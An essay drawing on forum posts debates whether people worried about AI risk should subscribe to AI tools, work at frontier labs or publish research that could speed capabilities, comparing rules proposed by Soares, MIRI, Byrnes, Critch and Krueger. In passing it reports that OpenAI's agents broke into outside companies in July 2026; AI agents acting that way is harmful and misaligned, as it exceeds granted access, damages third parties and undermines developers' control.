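Some people refuse to pay for AI tools because of AI risk. In *Cancelling GPT subscription*, adekcz (2024) argued that OpenAI had shown little enthusiasm for safety while trying to advance capabilities as far as possible, and that the departure of safety researchers had crossed a line. On this view, even a small payment supports a company doing something dangerous, and stopping the payment is easy.

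Participants in another forum discussion disagreed about whether such decisions matter. An OpenAI employee, writing in a personal capacity, said safety researchers who pay for ChatGPT bring in a negligible amount of money. He thought people who worry about paying are really asking what the purchase will signal to others. Someone who was refusing to subscribe replied that refusing was a reasonable way to treat a company widely blamed for starting an AI race.

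The refuser compared the choice to climate activists who don't fly. Few of them expect skipping a flight to make a noticeable difference to the climate, but their opponents can't accuse them of hypocrisy, and friends who ask about it hear their reasons. The OpenAI employee called this virtue signalling and warned that a group can keep displaying a virtue long after it stops being useful.

Both sides can be right about the financial effect of a subscription and still disagree about the signal sent by refusing to pay. If refusing persuades one legislator or one frontier engineer to take the danger more seriously, that could easily outweigh the second or so by which the subscription would have sped up AI. But cancelling quietly has only the financial effect, so the refuser has to tell people, and persuade more of them than the refusal puts off.

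Another option is to pay and offset the harm with a donation. One subscriber planned to match each payment to OpenAI with a donation to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation. A critic replied that safety research needs talented people and ideas more than money, so an equal donation doesn't cancel out the payment.

The gift would probably add more safety research than the subscription takes away, though the critic may be right about what safety research lacks. Suppose the world spends $500 million a year on safety research, an invented figure. A $240 gift would then be a hundred times as large a share of safety spending as the subscription is of OpenAI's revenue. Even if extra money were only a tenth as useful to safety research as that share suggests, the gift would add about ten times as much research as the subscription takes away by shortening the time left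 to do it.

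## What is lost when worried people stay away from AI, and what rules have been proposed?

If 100 worried researchers left frontier AI for good and nobody replaced them, their departure would delay dangerous AI by about nine days, based on the earlier estimate of a little over two hours per researcher. Critics of withdrawal think the world would lose far more than it gained, because those researchers also influence how AI companies behave and what governments believe.

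*I Would Have Solved Alignment* makes the most detailed case against staying away from AI. In it, 307th describes three kinds of withdrawal. Some people refuse to work on capabilities. Some avoid safety research that might also advance capabilities, or don't publish it. Others keep away from AI more generally, by not investing in it, building apps with it or joining online groups about AI art. 307th thinks nearly all of this is "highly counterproductive".

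### What 307th expects each withdrawal to cost

307th thinks the greatest loss comes when worried people leave capabilities work. The companies would still build powerful AI, but with fewer employees who cared about its dangers. In 2023, 307th thought very cautious people would likely build the first AGI. That prediction has looked optimistic since July 2026, when OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into outside companies, though a less worried staff might have done worse.

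Safety research would suffer too. Frontier companies that worry about the risk employ safety researchers, and in 2023 there were fewer of these jobs than qualified people who wanted them. If those companies closed or lost interest, the remaining researchers would have less computing power, weaker models to study and less contact with people who know how the best systems work. Developers would also be less likely to read the researchers' papers.

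307th also expects governments to become less willing to act. Worried people treat "capabilities research" and "alignment research" as fields of similar importance, but everyone else calls capabilities research "AI research". If all the worried people left that field, the remaining experts would agree that there was nothing to worry about. 307th points to the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on the risk of extinction, whose list of signatories begins with eminent AI researchers, not with Yudkowsky.

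A safety researcher who avoids all work that could also advance capabilities may rule out everything that could succeed. 307th expects the most promising safety research to be useful for capabilities too, because anyone who works out how to align a general AI will have to understand something about how to build one. Secrecy also stops safety researchers from learning from each other and keeps useful methods from developers.

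Some claim that if worried people stay away from AI in general, start-ups, investors and hobby groups will include fewer people willing to defend AI risk as a serious concern. This loss matters more among investors, who may be able to influence a company's safety policy, than in a forum about AI art, which has almost no say in what frontier developers do.

Much of the argument depends on how hard alignment is. 307th commented that it probably won't be very hard, and that the main danger is somebody building superintelligence without proper precautions. If so, it matters a lot who works at the leading companies. Steven Byrnes replied that caution is probably necessary for survival, but that experts strongly disagree about whether it is enough. If even a very careful company would fail with today's knowledge, extra time becomes more valuable and there is less benefit in having careful staff.

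### Where credibility comes from

One critic thought 307th had the point about credibility backwards. If most people who warn about AI are paid by companies building it, the public has reason to distrust them. The critic said Stuart Russell and Yoshua Bengio gained much of their credibility from *not* working at a leading company.

307th answered that both men became authorities by publishing AI research, and that people worried about AI now discourage each other from doing this. In time, 307th argued, new AI professors would tend to be people who didn't care about the risk. The critic thought this would take decades and that dangerous AI would arrive sooner. 307th thought it could happen faster, since OpenAI was founded in 2015 and had raised the profile of AI risk by 2022.

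They may both be right, because reputations for expertise and for independence come from different parts of a career. Geoffrey Hinton spent decades helping to create deep learning, then left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. People took his warning seriously because of his research, and leaving Google removed an obvious reason to doubt him.

Another commenter argued that when many bright people decide that working on capabilities is wrong, their decision changes expert opinion, but only if others notice it. A student who quietly chooses physics instead has much less effect than a well-known researcher who resigns and explains why.

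The same commenter pointed out that people who leave AI can still be productive by working on AI policy, persuading the public, or earning money elsewhere and donating it. Someone else thought the best alignment research was theoretical and didn't need large models, so researchers outside the companies would lose little. An engineer in the thread was unconvinced, because a safety method works only if every frontier developer adopts it. He doubted that a small group "carefully not talking to anyone else" could solve alignment, and was certain it couldn't get the solution adopted.

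### Influence inside the companies

In *Debate*, Ben and Lawrence took opposite sides on whether it is ethical to work at a company that advances AI capabilities. They chose the sides at random and looked for the strongest arguments, so the arguments aren't necessarily their own views.

Ben defended jobs at frontier companies for people who had a specific plan to prevent disaster or could use a senior position to warn the public. He also thought a few people might do good by rising through a company and then resigning dramatically, or by keeping power from someone worse. Lawrence accepted that these cases could exist, but guessed that they included fewer than ten of the thousands of people who had joined a frontier company citing safety. He argued that high pay and agreeable colleagues make it hard to think clearly, and that people who plan to use their influence later can always find a reason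 to wait.

Ben proposed setting up the incentives in advance. A new employee could publish a list of things that would make her resign, meet three trusted outsiders every three months, and promise to leave if two of them told her to. Lawrence doubted that many people would agree to this or keep the promise, but he thought they should test it. Ben wanted to try it with people considering such jobs.

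They also disagreed about what these employees would do otherwise. Ben guessed that the companies had about 100 safety researchers and 100 policy researchers, more than independent organisations could absorb, so most would take ordinary jobs at other technology or trading companies. This weakens the reply that people who withdraw will do other useful work on AI risk, though Ben seems to have thought many of them should leave anyway.

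A commenter under the debate compared frontier AI with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. The scientists learned only later that Germany was nowhere close, and the commenter would have joined them. The project is a less encouraging example for people who plan to leave when their reasons for joining disappear. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left in late 1944 after learning that Germany had given up its bomb programme, but almost all his colleagues stayed.

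Ben and Lawrence both give the example of Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although he expected this to cost him his shares. After the agreements became public, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce them. His departure changed how a frontier company treated its critics, but there is no sign that it slowed the company down. Lawrence said people keep talking about Kokotajlo because there are so few similar examples.

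The frontier employees' joint statement of July 2026 is better evidence for 307th's view, because the same number of outsiders would probably have received less attention. But the signatories turned to the government partly because no company would stop alone, which suggests they had limited power over their employers. OpenAI's later pauses followed security failures, so they are hard to attribute to the statement.

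Neither example shows what the companies would have done with fewer worried employees, or how much faster they advanced because worried people helped them. Resignations and open letters also provide no information about employees who stopped worrying after they joined.

Counting only time, the 100 researchers at the start would do better to stay than to leave if their influence raised the chance of a one-year pause by more than about 2.5 percentage points. An increase of that size gives an expected delay of about nine days, the same as their leaving would. The threshold would be much lower if their employers could easily replace them.

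The presence of worried people at AI companies could also make a pause less likely. In *Critch on career advice for junior AI-x-risk-concerned researchers*, safety researcher Andrew Critch worried that companies would fill up with people who were "concerned about safety" but did no relevant research, and that everyone would then feel safer than they were. A commenter under 307th's essay made a similar point by comparing AI companies to oil companies, which gain public approval for new projects by funding renewable energy and research on carbon capture.

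### Three people who need a rule

Several people have proposed rules for deciding which work to avoid. We can compare them by imagining three people:

- A student is about to start a doctorate in machine learning and will have to publish research to finish it.
- A safety researcher has been trying to make a model's reasoning easier to inspect. Along the way, she has found a trick that trains an equally good model with a sixth less computing power.
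- An experienced engineer has a job offer from the team that trains a frontier company's largest models.

The rules come from Nate Soares's *Request* (2023), MIRI's *2018 update our new research directions* (2018), Critch's career advice, and comments by Byrnes and one other person under 307th's essay. In *Considerations for trading off capabilities and safety impacts of AI research*, the researcher David Krueger proposed studying the question first.

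| Rule | Student | Safety researcher | Engineer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soares: don't push the frontier on purpose | Study, but don't choose a thesis meant to advance the frontier | Continue the research | Refuse the job |
| MIRI: keep results private by default | Learn, but publish only for a specific safety benefit | Keep the trick private | No advice |
| Byrnes: weigh each case | Compare the possible projects | Probably publish the safety result without the trick | Ask what the job would change, and keep asking after joining |
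| Commenter: take more care as a career advances | Study freely | Take care if she is well established | Take more care than a beginner would |
| Critch: learn first, contribute later | Learn, and don't call it safety work | Consider the trick's social effects | Allowed, but being there doesn't make AI safer |
| Krueger: study the trade-off | Find out which theses help frontier developers | Find out how soon others discover such tricks | Find out how much a replacement would achieve |

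### Soares: stop pushing the frontier on purpose

Soares objects to people deliberately advancing the frontier themselves, but not to safety research that advances it as a side effect. He doesn't want anyone to stop forever, because he thinks building AGI is eventually imperative, but he expects it to kill everyone if people build it before they understand what they are doing.

This gives the engineer a clear answer, but others can easily evade it. One commenter said nobody would see themselves as the villain, because everyone could claim to be advancing capabilities only as a regrettable side effect. Soares admitted that some people would make this excuse, but he thought the request was still worth making because many others openly push the frontier.

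A bigger weakness is that the purpose of someone's work can be a poor guide to its effect. The researcher's trick could bring dangerous AI forward by at most about four weeks, compared with about two hours for an ordinary engineer, yet the request applies only to the engineer. Soares has also encouraged researchers who study how models work to keep private any results that could significantly advance the frontier, but that rule is separate from the request.

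A job seeker asked under the post whether the request ruled out designing web pages at OpenAI, building infrastructure at a company behind the frontier, or working on something other than AI at Google. Another commenter advised working on applications of existing AI, and not taking even web or infrastructure jobs at a company that advances capabilities. By Soares's wording, a web designer at OpenAI doesn't push the frontier herself, but the commenter's rule excludes her job because it also depends on what her employer does.

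Someone else suggested that safety organisations should hire as many people as possible, just to keep them out of capabilities work. A critic replied that this would encourage people to go into capabilities so that somebody would pay them to leave.

### MIRI: keep results private by default

MIRI adopted its rule while Soares ran the organisation. Under the rule, MIRI would keep most results internal unless staff explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI was trying to clarify basic ideas about AI, and Soares thought it was very hard to predict what else such ideas might lead to.

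He compared MIRI's ideas with two areas of mathematics. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with a lower and an upper limit, which makes errors easier to control but doesn't make computers faster. If MIRI's ideas were like interval arithmetic, it should publish them widely. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph, but it was central to how researchers developed machine learning. MIRI couldn't tell which its ideas would resemble.

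Soares also thought that secrecy would help researchers think. He and his colleagues had noticed themselves avoiding ideas because they hadn't yet worked out whether they were dangerous. They reported thinking more freely at retreats where everyone knew that nothing would be shared outside. 307th describes the same fear of having dangerous ideas, but regards secrecy as part of the problem.

MIRI expected the policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting researchers, raising money and getting useful criticism would be harder, and outsiders might waste time rediscovering its results. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy would at least produce data about the consequences of such a step.

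Some of that data appears in *Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience* (2023). Kwa spent a year on a small MIRI team trying to learn Soares's way of thinking. But Soares wouldn't tell the team most of his detailed ideas about AI, because they were too close to capabilities. Team members had to work out which of their thoughts came from his before sharing anything outside, so they mostly didn't share. When Kwa later discussed the project with an outside researcher, he heard objections that would have made him leave sooner.

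Kwa concluded that they had been "overly cautious". The theory was that Soares's way of thinking would spread to other safety researchers, then to OpenAI, and speed up its work. Kwa didn't think they had enough evidence for this. He suggested that a team work in public until it starts getting impressive results, then become secretive.

His experience is only one case, and he also blames the team's inexperience, Soares's unusual methods and poor communication. A teammate objected to the negative tone of his account. Soares wrote in 2020 that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", but the problem was very hard, and the work might have failed even if it had been done publicly.

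Kwa's advice is hard for the safety researcher to apply because she already has an impressive result. She could show it to a few trusted colleagues, who could check whether it works before she decides whether to publish. The student has less choice, since a doctorate normally requires publication. A rule about publishing doesn't help the engineer, because her employer would still receive all her discoveries.

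### Byrnes: weigh each case

Byrnes decides case by case whether to publish, based on whether he thinks the benefits outweigh the downsides. He finds this "super annoying and stressful" and never learns whether he was right.

He finds the decision easier when an idea is important and people will have to discover it to build AGI. He keeps it to himself and can privately continue any safety research that depends on it. Someone else will eventually publish the idea, and he can then discuss that research.

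This rule works well for the safety researcher's trick for making training cheaper, because other researchers don't need the trick to use her method for inspecting a model's reasoning. The rule is riskier for an idea that safety research needs, because outsiders may have to wait years to use it. Frontier companies have also become more secretive since Byrnes wrote in 2023, so a company might discover the idea and never publish it.

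Byrnes suggests that someone who joins OpenAI hoping to make it safer should regularly check what she is working on, whether she is speaking up as she intended, and whether social pressure is changing her views. This could work, but she would be judging her own case, so Ben's panel of outsiders would be a useful addition.

307th thought most people would do more good if they stopped thinking about timelines and asked only how to reduce AI risk. Byrnes replied that timelines are part of AI risk, and that someone who ignored them would miss cases of "massive timeline-shortening for infinitesimal benefit".

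### Take more care as a career advances

Another commenter under 307th's essay suggested that people early in their careers should worry less about speeding up AI, so that they don't become paralysed, and take more care as they advance. Similarly, an anonymous adviser in 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* thinks people early in their careers should probably take a technical job at an AI company if they can get one and would find it more interesting than their other options. The adviser thinks the skills they gain probably do more good than their junior work does harm.

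The rule suits most students, whose research is unlikely to change the frontier. But seniority is only a rough measure of influence, since a student built the 2012 image-recognition network. The rule also requires the most restraint once people are experienced and have the most to lose. By then, an engineer may depend on a high salary and have years of friendships at work.

The 80,000 Hours adviser also recommends asking about jobs on a company's safety team. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that this doesn't remove the problem, because safety methods can also help developers improve their products.

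### Critch: learn first, contribute later

Critch thinks advisers shouldn't tell people who are worried about AI to go into capabilities work so that they will be "around to help make it safe". He thinks "just standing nearby" doesn't help, and that people who believe it does may even found competing companies. But he doesn't want to discourage worried people who are considering a career in AI.

He advises that person to enter a good graduate programme and concentrate on whatever helps her understand safety. Her early research needn't be useful to anyone else, and she shouldn't pretend that it makes AI safer. Once she can contribute to safety research, she should start thinking about the social effects of her results. In *"Taking AI Risk Seriously" (thoughts by Critch)*, he also suggests that people with enough savings quit their jobs to study AI full-time, and recommends reading the latest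 papers from DeepMind and OpenAI.

This is good advice for the student, but it gives the engineer little reason to refuse. Critch says that his main fear is a false sense of security, not a slight advance in capabilities. An engineer who admits that she is only building stronger AI avoids the self-deception he warns about, but she speeds up AI just as much.

Learning to do safety research can also be hard to distinguish from advancing capabilities. A commenter on Critch's advice gave the example of making AI learn from less data. That would normally count as capabilities work, but it might also help an AI learn human values before its developers lost patience and cut corners. The commenter saw arguments for and against safety researchers working on it.

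### Krueger: study the trade-off first

Krueger noticed that many safety researchers didn't worry much about advancing capabilities, because they expected someone else to make the same advance within about six months. He mostly agreed, since whenever he had turned down an ambitious capabilities project, he had seen someone else do it soon afterwards. But he suspected that he and his colleagues believed this partly because they wanted to continue their research, and nobody he knew of had examined the claim thoroughly.

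He proposed that one to four people spend some time on the question, perhaps up to two years if it proved tractable. They would write guidelines on when researchers should worry about advancing capabilities, and when that worry is reason enough to stop a project or change how they publish it. The three people in the table have to decide before any results are available, but such a study could replace some of the guesses behind decisions like theirs.

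Researchers could begin by writing down the ideas they decide not to publish and giving the dated, sealed notes to someone they trust. Others could later check how long each idea took to appear elsewhere. Krueger's memory isn't a reliable substitute for these records, because people notice when a rival publishes their old idea more easily than they notice that nobody has. The study would miss discoveries that companies kept secret, so it would overestimate how long some ideas stayed unknown.
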